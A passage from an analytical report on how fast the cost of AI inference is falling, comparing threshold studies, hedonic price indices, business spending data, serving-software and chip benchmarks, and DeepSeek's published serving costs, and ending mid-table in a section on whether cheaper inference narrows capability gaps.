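6. **What do providers do with the money they save?** The optimistic view needs them to spend some of it on screening and testing. Their spending on safeguards, as a share of all computing, would show whether they do.

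7. **Does cheap access make people less dependent on a few companies?** Falling prices alone cannot settle this. It also matters how far affordable models trail the best ones, and whether customers can switch providers or run a good model themselves.

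## How fast the cost of using models has fallen

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper run from 7% a year to a factor of several hundred. Most of them can be right at once, because they track different prices. Some researchers follow the cheapest way to reach a given test score, others follow the price lists of the whole market, and two companies record what businesses actually pay. (A fall of "ten times a year" means that a price drops to a tenth, or by 90%.)

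### The cheapest way to reach a score

The threshold method tracks the price of a fixed level of performance. For each date, the researcher finds the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score, then fits a trend line to these models' prices.

In 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks and found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. One was GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024 Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, scored 53% at $0.12. The lowest price for GPT-4's score had fallen about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch's estimate for this score is higher, at 40-fold a year, because its trend line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

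The top of Epoch's range rests on very little data. The figure of 900 is for the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same exam, and the trend is based on four models released within seven months. Epoch warned at the time that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

The estimate also depends on how the line is fitted. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applied the threshold method to two programming benchmarks. For one of them, Aider Polyglot, three ways of fitting a line to the same points gave halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months. At those rates, the cost would fall by a factor of about 30, 360 or 3,200 in a year.

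Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, got a much lower and narrower range. They took the lowest price of each model from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and records their prices, for April 2024 to November 2025. They then multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used on each of three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix. From these they kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation:

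log (cost of running the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × logit (score) + *c* × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln (*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The number *c* is the yearly change in cost for a constant score, estimated as a 5- to 10-fold fall. The estimate for bug-fixing is the least certain, with 21 data points compared with 138 for GPQA Diamond.

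They give three reasons why their figure is lower than Epoch's:

- They counted tokens, which raises the cost of reasoning models, the kind that write out long working before they answer.
- Their data begin in April 2024, so they miss the first year and a half of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.
- They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Even their rate describes only the models that offer the best value. When they included all the others, the rate almost halved. The rate also depended heavily on the score. The cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7.

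Over the same months, the cost of running record-holding models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because developers keep using more computing to reach record scores, and the cost of reaching those scores then falls. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at full effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scores on GPQA Diamond would have improved only about half as fast if the cost of running the test had stayed the same.

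### Epoch's new estimate

Epoch researchers David Roodman and Luke Emberson returned to the question in *The plunging price of thought* (2026). This time they looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score across models, reasoning settings and token limits, so their figures are costs per question, not prices per token. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the original, roughly a 13-fold drop.

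The rate differs by subject. According to a summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that costs fell 16 to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7 to 10-fold on puzzles based on games such as chess. Its most striking example comes from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini (which the summary calls o3), released on 31 January 2025, could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's new series, did equally well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

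This decline is so much faster than the average partly because 75% was still a high score in early 2025. Roodman and Emberson find that the cost of reaching a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first achieves it, which is a 75-fold drop over a year. Two years later, the cost falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold over a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

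Suppose a task costs $1,000 when it first becomes possible, and the rate of decline slows evenly between those two figures. It would cost about $27 after one year and $3 after two. Most of the dollar saving comes within the first few months, which shortens the time available to build defences before a dangerous capability becomes affordable.

Prices can also change abruptly. OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models three weeks after their launch, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported on 30 July. The price of Luna, one of the two, fell by 80%, so any figure based on Luna's price alone differs fivefold depending on whether it uses the July price or the August one.

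Two less formal estimates also show steep falls in cost. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* puts Luna's cost per task at about 6% of what comparable performance cost a year earlier, a 17-fold fall. OpenAI is advertising its own product, but the figure is close to Epoch's. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from a company that writes software for neuroscience, uses Artificial Analysis's composite score over nine tests. A score that cost $1.22 per task to reach in February 2026 cost $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall. The company wanted a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and check whether each had reused certain datasets. This cost a little over $100 in August. The same quality of reading would have cost several thousand dollars in March.

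### Price indices for the whole market

A threshold study tracks only the cheapest model that meets its threshold at any given time. Most customers don't buy that model, and statistical agencies need an average across all models on the market to adjust economic output for inflation.

The crudest average uses list prices alone. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, or fell by 47% and 36% a year. Flagship prices showed almost no trend, with time explaining only 3% of their variation. However, Du sorts models partly by price, so a model that becomes cheap enough moves to another tier, and its price fall is left out of the original tier's trend. List prices also don't account for quality, and the cheap models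 of 2026 can do far more than the expensive ones of 2020.

Economists have two standard ways of holding quality constant when they measure price changes. A matched-model index compares each product's price only with the same product's price a month earlier. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how much more buyers pay for each extra unit of quality, and that estimate is used to calculate how prices would have changed if quality had stayed the same.

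An invented market with three models shows the difference. A and B are on sale in spring, and C joins them in autumn:

| Model | Capability | Price in spring | Price in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 3 | not on sale | $2 |

The matched-model index records no change, because A and B cost what they did before and C has no earlier price to compare. The index will include any later change in C's price, but it will never include the better value C offered on its first day.

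The hedonic index fits all five prices at once:

log price = constant + *β* × capability + month effect

With these numbers, each extra point of capability multiplies the price by 1.74. The average price (the geometric mean, which suits percentage changes) is $2 in both spring and autumn, but average capability rises from 1.5 to 2. That extra half point multiplies the price by √1.74, or 1.32. Buyers in autumn therefore pay $2 for capability that would have cost $2.64 in spring, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 24%.

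The threshold method gives a third figure, a 50% fall, because the cheapest model with a capability of at least 2 cost $4 in spring and costs $2 in autumn.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds both kinds of index for the real market from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu measured capability by combining 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a single scale. Exam boards use the same statistics to compare candidates who took different exams.

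The matched-model index fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in natural logarithms). The hedonic index fell by 40% a year (0.51), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89). As in the invented market, the whole fall came from better models. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year.

Most of the decline happened in a few months when important new models appeared. February and September 2025 together account for half of it. Zhu attributes a third of the February fall to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap open-weight reasoning model, and 43% of the September fall to GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so the data fit either a modest rise or a modest fall.

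Zhu's first version ran to August 2026 and reported a faster decline, 0.73 a year. But August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and most of the listings changed between the two sources. The 203 models with prices in both July and August showed a median change of zero. Zhu concluded that the August drop came from the change of source and ended the series in July. This seems right, though Zhu discloses having made the decision after seeing the August figures. The index therefore excludes the effects of OpenAI's price cut to Luna and of the cuts Anthropic announced in August.

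An older OECD index gives a similar rate to Zhu's. The OECD estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, which Zhu converts to a fall of 59% a year (0.88 in logarithms). The OECD index also covers image and sound models, so the two are only roughly comparable.

### Models that have seen the test

Every method that holds quality constant relies on benchmark scores, and some scores are too high because of what researchers call contamination. Benchmark questions circulate on the internet, where developers collect training text. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

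Benchmark contamination can make a threshold study overstate the fall in cost. Suppose a cheap new model would score 60% on unfamiliar questions but scores 75% on a benchmark because its training data included some of the answers. The study would then use this model's price as the cost of a 75% score, although a model that can score 75% on unfamiliar questions still costs more.

Zhu looked for contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. A clean benchmark should be equally hard for any two models of the same overall ability, whenever they came out. Six of the nine benchmarks that allowed this check failed it. Contamination would produce this result, but so could other differences between models from different years. The best test would compare models released before a benchmark's publication with models released after it, but seven of the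 ten benchmarks are older than nearly all the models, so that comparison isn't possible.

Zhu then recalculated everything without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. The price index changed a great deal:

| Treatment of errors in the capability estimates | Yearly fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall, without the six |
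|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (chosen in advance) | 40% | 29% |
| Regression calibration | 53% | 30% |
| Estimates taken as exact | 59% | 32% |

The rows differ because a model's place on the capability scale is an estimate, and there are several ways to handle the uncertainty. Zhu's main method draws 20 plausible values for each model's capability, which accounts for the uncertainty but weakens the measured link between capability and price. Another method treats the estimates as exact. Regression calibration pulls the least certain estimates towards the average for models of the same age. Zhu does not claim to know which method is correct.

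The columns differ because a hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are, as well as how they rank. Without the six benchmarks, the models on sale improved by about as much as before, but the price difference for each step of capability was roughly half as large when Zhu treated the estimates as exact. In the invented market, if each point of capability multiplied the price by 1.32 instead of 1.74, the same improvement would produce a fall of 13% instead of 24%.

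The cautious reading of Zhu's data is therefore a fall of about 30% a year. Even this is uncertain, because two of the three intervals in the right-hand column include zero. But all six central estimates are several times larger than the 7% from the matched-model index.

### Cost per task

Zhu also tried to measure the cost of a finished task, by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The logarithm of the resulting index rose by 0.31 a year in one version, rose by 0.79 in another and fell by 0.48 in a third, and all the intervals included zero. Zhu concludes that the data do not establish a fall in the quality-adjusted cost per task.

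Zhu's data cannot test Epoch's figure of 13 times a year, so the two results do not contradict each other. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply each count to all the earlier months. If a developer had made a model less wordy in the spring, the series would not show the saving. More importantly, Epoch's result depends on the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score at some time, and Zhu's series includes only 14 of them, so it will miss most of the fall.

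Benchmark questions are also a narrow kind of task. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that real work includes retries, checking and human approval, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. If drafting a contract with a model costs $0.50 and a lawyer charges $50 to check it, a tenfold fall in the model's price lowers the total by less than 1%. When a computer can do the checking, for example by testing whether a program runs or crashes, nearly the whole cost can fall with the price of inference.

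### What businesses pay

List prices leave out discounts, and they give a model that nobody buys the same weight as a popular one. Two companies publish indices of what customers spend per million tokens. Ramp, which manages company spending, uses data on what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Silicon Data, a market-data firm, weights prices by the volume of tokens sold.

Both indices fell steeply in 2026. In October, *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Ramp's index was down 48% from its late-February peak of $1.22, and Silicon Data's was down 54% from its late-May peak of $2.07. Measuring from a peak gives the largest possible fall, so these figures shouldn't be extrapolated to yearly rates. Ramp's series also seems to have changed over time, since *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) gave its peak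 as $1.15, in March.

Part of the fall came from price cuts that OpenAI and Anthropic made in the summer. Roytburg reports that from 1 August to early September, the average price Ramp's customers paid fell 38% for OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22% for Anthropic, to 90 cents.

Another part came from customers switching to cheaper models. By Ramp's count, frontier models' share of use dropped from 53% in early August to 45% in September, as companies began to steer staff towards mid-range models. Switching lowers the average price paid even if no model's price changes. A firm that buys half its tokens at $2 and half at $0.50 pays $1.25 on average. If it buys one fifth at $2 and the rest at $0.50, its average falls by 36% to $0.80.

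Phillips's sources also mention a move to open-weight models. This can lower Silicon Data's index but not Ramp's, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Just 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models. The switching in Ramp's figures must have been mostly among OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The third cause is caching. Agents mostly resend text that the provider has already stored, and providers charge much less for it. Chris Clark co-founded OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models. He told Phillips that the growing use of agents is therefore lowering the average price.

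This makes the price per token a poor guide to the bill. The agent described earlier submits 3.45 million input tokens over a job, but only 118,000 of them are new. If new input costs $1 per million tokens and cached input costs 10 cents, the job's input costs 45 cents, an average of 13 cents per million. A single question with 20,000 tokens of new input costs 2 cents, or $1 per million. A customer who moves from single questions to agents therefore pays 87% less per input token on average, but over 20 times as much for each job. In a milder version of this pattern, businesses in Ramp's data used more tokens in August and September while their total spending stayed flat.

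### Why the estimates disagree

On a common scale, the main results look like this:

| Source | What it tracks | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token for a score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Roodman and Emberson | Lowest cost per question for a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
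| OECD | Quality-adjusted list prices | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Quality-adjusted list prices | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, matched-model | The same model's list price | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |

The gap is only partly due to the upper rows following the cheapest models while the lower rows follow the whole market. Zhu also calculated the lowest price per token among models at least as capable as the median model of January 2025, which fell by a factor of 1.6 a year. For models in the top quarter by the same standard, it fell by a factor of 2.3, although this figure is very uncertain. Both factors are far below 13.

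Some of the remaining difference comes from the levels of performance measured. Half the models on sale in January 2025 had, by definition, already reached the median, so that level was no longer new, and Epoch's results show that older levels get cheaper more slowly. Even so, Epoch finds that the price of reaching levels two years old falls by a factor of 4.7 a year, about three times Zhu's lower figure.

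The number of tokens per answer presumably explains much of the rest. Suppose last year's model needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, at $4 per million, and this year's needs 1,000, at $1 per million. The price per token has fallen fourfold, but the cost of the solution has fallen fortyfold, from 4 cents to a tenth of a cent. Gundlach and colleagues found that counting tokens made the fall look slower, because their data cover the months when wordy reasoning models first arrived. Once such models exist, developers can train them to reason more briefly, and counting tokens then makes the fall look faster.

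For 56 models sold through OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu could also weight the hedonic index by use. The index fell by a factor of about 7 a year without the weights and about 22 with them, which suggests that customers chose models that offered more for the price. The matched-model index for the same models rose by about 27% a year without weights and 20% with them. These figures cover one marketplace in one year and have wide margins of error, but they show that an index that counts every listing equally may understate the fall in prices for people who shop around.

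All these series measure prices, and a price can fall because the seller accepts a loss. Nils Lehr, another reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's summary, pointed out that investors have been covering large losses at AI companies and that prices would probably have fallen more slowly without their money. If the investors stopped, some of the fall could reverse.

The threshold estimates are the most relevant to misuse, because a criminal who wants a particular result needs the cheapest model that can deliver it, whatever the average market price. The same is true of a hospital that wants a tool to find security holes in its own network. Evidence since 2024 suggests that each could expect the cost of a fixed level of performance to fall by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year, and faster while that level is new.

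That range is based on exam questions, programming problems and game puzzles, and the cost of breaking into a network may fall at a different rate. It is also based on the prices of commercial providers, who can refuse a request or close an account. None of the series tracks what someone pays to avoid those providers by running a model only for themselves. That person loses the benefit of batching, which made a 56-fold difference in the worked example of the 70-billion-parameter model.

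## How much of the fall comes from serving systems

The price of a given level of performance can fall for five reasons:

1. Better serving software gets more tokens out of the same chip.
2. Newer chips produce more tokens per dollar of rent.
3. A smaller model matches an older, larger one, so each token takes less work.
4. Sellers accept thinner margins.
5. Sellers charge less than their costs, and investors cover the loss.

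Only better software counts as progress in serving systems, but all five causes multiply together. In this invented example, the price of a fixed level of performance falls from $9.60 to $1.00 per million tokens in a year:

| Cause | What changes | Price divided by | New price | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | 60% more tokens from the same chip | 1.6 | $6.00 | 21% |
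| Chips | 50% more tokens per dollar of rent | 1.5 | $4.00 | 18% |
| Smaller model | Half the work per token | 2 | $2.00 | 31% |
| Thinner margin | Price drops from 1.6 times cost to cost | 1.6 | $1.25 | 21% |
| Sale at a loss | Price drops to 80% of cost | 1.25 | $1.00 | 10% |

The five factors multiply to 9.6, although the seller's cost fell only 4.8-fold, from $6.00 to $1.25.

Each share in the last column is the logarithm of that row's factor divided by the logarithm of 9.6. Shares in dollars would depend on the order of the rows. Serving software takes $3.60 off the price at the top of the table, but the same improvement would take off only 60 cents at the bottom.

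Nobody outside the companies can fill in such a table for real prices, so researchers have instead tried to remove the effects of the causes one at a time.

### The estimate of 3 times a year

Gundlach and colleagues first tried to separate out the effect of changing profit margins. They repeated their regression using only open-weight models, whose prices competition should hold near cost, and took the cheapest host for each. The cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond's science questions and 4.7-fold on competition mathematics, compared with 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold when closed models were included. Shrinking margins at closed developers may explain the gap, which is much larger for mathematics.

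Next they removed the effect of better chips, using an earlier Epoch estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of hardware performance drops 30% a year:

4.6 × 0.7 = 3.2 and 4.7 × 0.7 = 3.3

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is about 3-fold a year, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. The result depends on counting only the models that offered the best value when they appeared. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement in chips alone would predict.

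"Algorithmic" here covers anything that reduces the computation needed for a task. That includes changes to the model, such as better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation (training a small model on the output of a large one). The estimate also includes better serving software, because a price recorded in 2024 reflects the software of 2024. So the figure of 3 combines the first and third rows of the invented table, and the calculation doesn't separate them.

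An earlier version of the work, an essay on LessWrong, helps separate gains in serving systems from gains in the models, though it was written for a different purpose. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared the prices that hosts charged on roughly one date in mid-2025 for models released at different times. Old and new models were therefore running on the same generation of chips and software, and a host can usually apply a better scheduler to a 2024 model as easily as to a 2025 one. Yet the price of a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell between 3-fold and 12-fold for each later year of release, depending on the method, so most of that fall must come from the models.

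The inference isn't conclusive. Engineers spend less effort tuning old models, and an old model with few users runs in small, expensive batches, which would make newer models look better than they are. But Gundlach and colleagues also split the fall directly into the number of parameters a model uses per token, which smaller models reduce, and the price per parameter, which better serving reduces. Among high-quality models, the price per parameter changed relatively little.

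### Chips have improved by more than their arithmetic speed

The 30% adjustment for hardware is probably too small. Decoding depends mainly on memory, so a chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many tokens it can produce. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch built the index because inference can improve much more than raw computing speed suggests.

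*Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a blog post by Nexithon Technologies, reports Epoch's estimate that Nvidia's GB300 chip has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent work. The GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast.

Part of the gain comes from how the chips are linked. The GB300 and B300 use the same silicon, but the GB300 sits in a rack that links 72 chips at high speed, while the B300 comes in groups of eight. The rack gives each chip about 1.9 times the capacity because a large mixture-of-experts model can be spread over more chips, leaving each with fewer parameters to read. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a model with 670 billion parameters spread over 32 linked chips, so that each chip reads about 21 billion. In a group of eight, each chip would have to read about 84 billion.

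These figures allow a rough check on the estimate of 3 times a year. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a GB300 at $2.31 an hour and an H100 at $1.17. With 25 times the capacity at about twice the cost, the GB300 does nearly 13 times as much agent work per dollar. The two chips reached customers about three years apart, so the improvement was roughly 2.3-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' adjustment. Dividing 4.6 by 2.3 leaves algorithmic progress of only 2 times a year.

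That correction is too large for their period, which ended in November 2025, when few hosts could have had GB300s. Their benchmarks also used exam questions rather than long agent sessions. The right figure is probably between 2 and 3.

Epoch also combined the index with data on chip sales to measure the world's total capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing power had therefore become about 1.8 times as useful for agents.

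Nexithon Technologies credits serving software with some of this difference. But Li multiplied the number of chips of each type by a score for that type, so the growth seems to come mostly from what was inside the chips and racks that companies bought. More capacity also doesn't guarantee lower prices, because rents rise when demand grows faster than supply, as H100 rents did in the winter of 2025–26.

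### Tests that hold the model fixed

The cleanest evidence on serving software comes from repeatedly running one model on one chip as the software changes. SemiAnalysis does this in InferenceX, a public benchmark that covers about a thousand chips. Because the model never changes, neither smaller models nor sellers' margins can affect the result.

A fair comparison also has to hold the speed for each user constant. Nexithon Technologies reports results for Nvidia's newest rack system, Vera Rubin. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second in total, but each user got only 32. With five requests, the same type of system gave each user 161 tokens a second and produced 804 in total. A vendor can therefore make an improvement look much larger by comparing the total output of its new system serving many requests with that of an old system serving only a few.

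Patel and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, and Quilici and colleagues later added newer models and recorded agent sessions. Their main results are:

| What changed | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software for AMD's MI355X, under two months | DeepSeek-R1 | Almost twice the tokens at the same speed per user |
| Software for Nvidia's B200, about four months | DeepSeek-R1 | Twice the tokens at some speeds |
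| Software for Nvidia's GB200, just over a month | DeepSeek-R1 | 20% more tokens at full load |
| Software for Nvidia's older H200, four months | DeepSeek-R1 | No change |
| Speculative decoding switched on | DeepSeek-R1 | Cost per million tokens down from $0.251 to $0.057 |
| Old caches moved to ordinary memory | DeepSeek-V4 | 82% more output tokens |
| Nvidia's Hopper chips (such as the H100) replaced by its Blackwell chips (such as the GB300) | DeepSeek-R1 | 9.7 to 65 times the tokens per dollar |
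| Nvidia's H100 replaced by its B300 | Qwen3.5 | 12 times the tokens per dollar |

Most software gains come in the first months of a chip's life. Patel and colleagues attribute the flat result for the H200 to its software having been close to the theoretical limit for this kind of work from the start. So a doubling in two months can't be extrapolated to a 64-fold gain in a year.

However, new kinds of work create new inefficiencies to fix. Quilici and colleagues found that once agents made up much of the traffic, serving software written for short, single questions handled agents' long sessions badly. SGLang, for instance, had to prepare new chip code for nearly every prompt length. Letting one version of the code handle any length raised output by 27%.

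The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius report a larger gain from caching, though both have a commercial interest in the result. They served recorded coding sessions on a single eight-chip machine for eight hours. When the machine could keep old caches on shared disks, it produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per chip-hour as when it used only the chips' own memory. Without the disks, 60% of its prefill work was recomputing text it had already processed.

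The chip comparisons partly reflect differences in number precision. At one particular speed per user, the GB300 produced up to 100 times as many tokens as an H100, but the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit numbers. When both used 8-bit numbers, the GB300 produced up to 65 times as many. One could credit the rest of the gain to the chip, which has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, to the software that uses those circuits, or to the developers who train models to tolerate the rounding.

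The figure also depends on speed. It is 9.7 for users who get 40 tokens a second and 65 for users who get 116. Old chips can reach high speeds only with very small batches, so they compare worst at those speeds.

The saving from speculative decoding is similarly hard to attribute. DeepSeek trained R1's guessing layers along with the rest of the model, so the 4.4-fold saving comes partly from the model. It is also far larger than Erdil's calculations suggest, presumably because the test required a high speed per user, which plain decoding can deliver only at great expense.

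A fast server can also give wrong answers. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in SGLang that put cached results in the wrong places. In a test with long shared prompts, the system found the right fact in 2 of 128 cases before the repair and in all 128 afterwards. A test of speed alone would have missed the fault, so InferenceX now checks accuracy as well. Patel and colleagues admit, however, that its school mathematics questions are too easy to catch small losses of accuracy.

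Other benchmarks also show that new hardware makes a large difference. Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt of electricity at an acceptable speed. Forkast reports that the GB300 rack served roughly 20 times as many per megawatt as the H200.

Nvidia also has competitors now. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's chips match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost per token for one open-weight model, GLM 5.3. Competition could lower prices without any technical advance, because Nvidia has room to cut them. Patel and colleagues put its gross margin at 75%, which means it sells chips for four times what they cost to make. Some of the fall credited to "better chips" could therefore come from chipmakers' thinner margins.

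### DeepSeek's accounts for one day

Sellers rarely publish what serving costs them. DeepSeek did so once, for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, when its main models were V3 and R1. The prices and machines are now out of date, but the figures still show how cost compared with price.

DeepSeek used 226.75 machines on average, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported, each with eight of Nvidia's H800 chips. The company assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour:

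226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives the token counts, and Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* the price list for R1. Together they show what the day's traffic would have earned at R1's prices:

| Tokens | Billions | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| New input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
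| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding. Serving cost about 11 cents per million tokens, and the average price would have been 72 cents, or 6.5 times as much. DeepSeek reported this as a profit of 545% of cost.

The real profit was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, people used the website and app for free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. The cost covers only chip rental, not staff, research or model training.

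Even so, the gap shows how far a price can be from the cost of serving. DeepSeek could have cut R1's price by four-fifths without improving its software and still covered the rent on the chips used by paying customers. A study of prices would have recorded that cut as a fivefold gain in efficiency.

The accounts also show roughly how much one serving method, caching, reduced the computation. The cache supplied 56% of the input tokens. Without it, DeepSeek would have run prefill on 608 billion tokens instead of 266 billion, or 2.3 times as many.

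### Whether investors pay for the fall

Nils Lehr had the opposite worry about Epoch's estimates, that investors' money holds prices down. A steady subsidy lowers prices but doesn't make them fall faster. Suppose serving costs drop fivefold a year, from $10 to $2 to 40 cents. A seller who always charges 80% of cost will charge $8, then $1.60, then 32 cents, which is still a fivefold fall each year. To turn that into a tenfold yearly fall, a seller who starts by charging full cost would have to charge half of cost after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Few investors would put up with that for long. Shrinking margins have a similar limit. Gundlach and colleagues point out that competition stops lowering prices once they reach cost, while technical progress can continue.

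For open-weight models, there is some direct evidence against a subsidy. Patel and colleagues compared the costs they had measured with the prices charged by Crusoe, a cloud company that hosts DeepSeek-R1. Crusoe charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. If it used good chips and up-to-date software, its costs were at most $0.226 and $2.955, leaving gross margins of up to 83% and 45%. Idle machines would reduce these margins, but they would have to be idle nearly half the time to eliminate the margin on output.

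The big closed developers are harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total doesn't show what it cost to answer customers, because developers also use computing for training and research. They also use some inference themselves. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had been doubling roughly every month.

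A company can lose billions even if the price of every answer it sells covers the cost of running the model. If its investors left, it might have to stop training new models, but it could keep selling the existing ones at the same price. The objection that investors are subsidizing low prices is much stronger if the answers sell at a loss, and a company's total spending doesn't show whether they do. The question matters less for open-weight models, because any firm that can cover the running cost can keep hosting them.

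### How large the share could be

The work of Gundlach and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on the share from serving systems, because its figures for algorithmic progress cover better models and better serving together. On the logarithmic scale used in the invented example, algorithmic progress of 3.2 times a year accounts for about 70% of the 5.3-fold fall on science questions and about 48% of the 11.7-fold fall on mathematics. With the larger correction for chips, these shares drop to about 41% and 28%.

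The LessWrong essay suggests that better models account for most of this, so serving software alone probably explains about a third or less of the fall in price at fixed performance. This is a guess based on wide intervals and a handful of benchmarks, and it applies to 2024 and 2025, before agents created so much new waste for serving engineers to remove.

The share is much larger for someone who keeps using the same model, because they gain nothing from smaller models. Any lasting fall in the cost of running their model must come from software and chips. The InferenceX results suggest that software can double a new chip's output within months but add almost nothing to an old one's, and that moving from H100 to Blackwell chips raises output per dollar roughly tenfold or more. Much of the software gain therefore goes to operators who can afford to keep buying new machines.

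## Whether cheaper inference narrows the gap between leaders and others

A tenfold fall in the cost of inference lets both a student with $20 and a company with $20 million buy ten times as much of it. Whether the student catches up depends on how much each gains from the extra inference. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead in most areas. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect the lead to shrink until it hardly matters. Ord considers the opposite change, in which the best answers need more inference than before, so some of his conclusions have to be reversed to apply here.

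### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling training costs. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model than before (the performance effect). As an example of how quickly these costs can fall, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

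Their curves have no numbers, so here is an invented example that uses inference instead of training. Suppose a user's score on some class of difficult jobs is 40 when they spend $1 per job, and rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in spending. One of these jobs is dangerous and requires a score of 70.

| Fall in cost | Individual, $1 a job | Small firm, $100 a job | Leader, $10,000 a job | Price of a score of 70 |
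|---|---|---|---|---|
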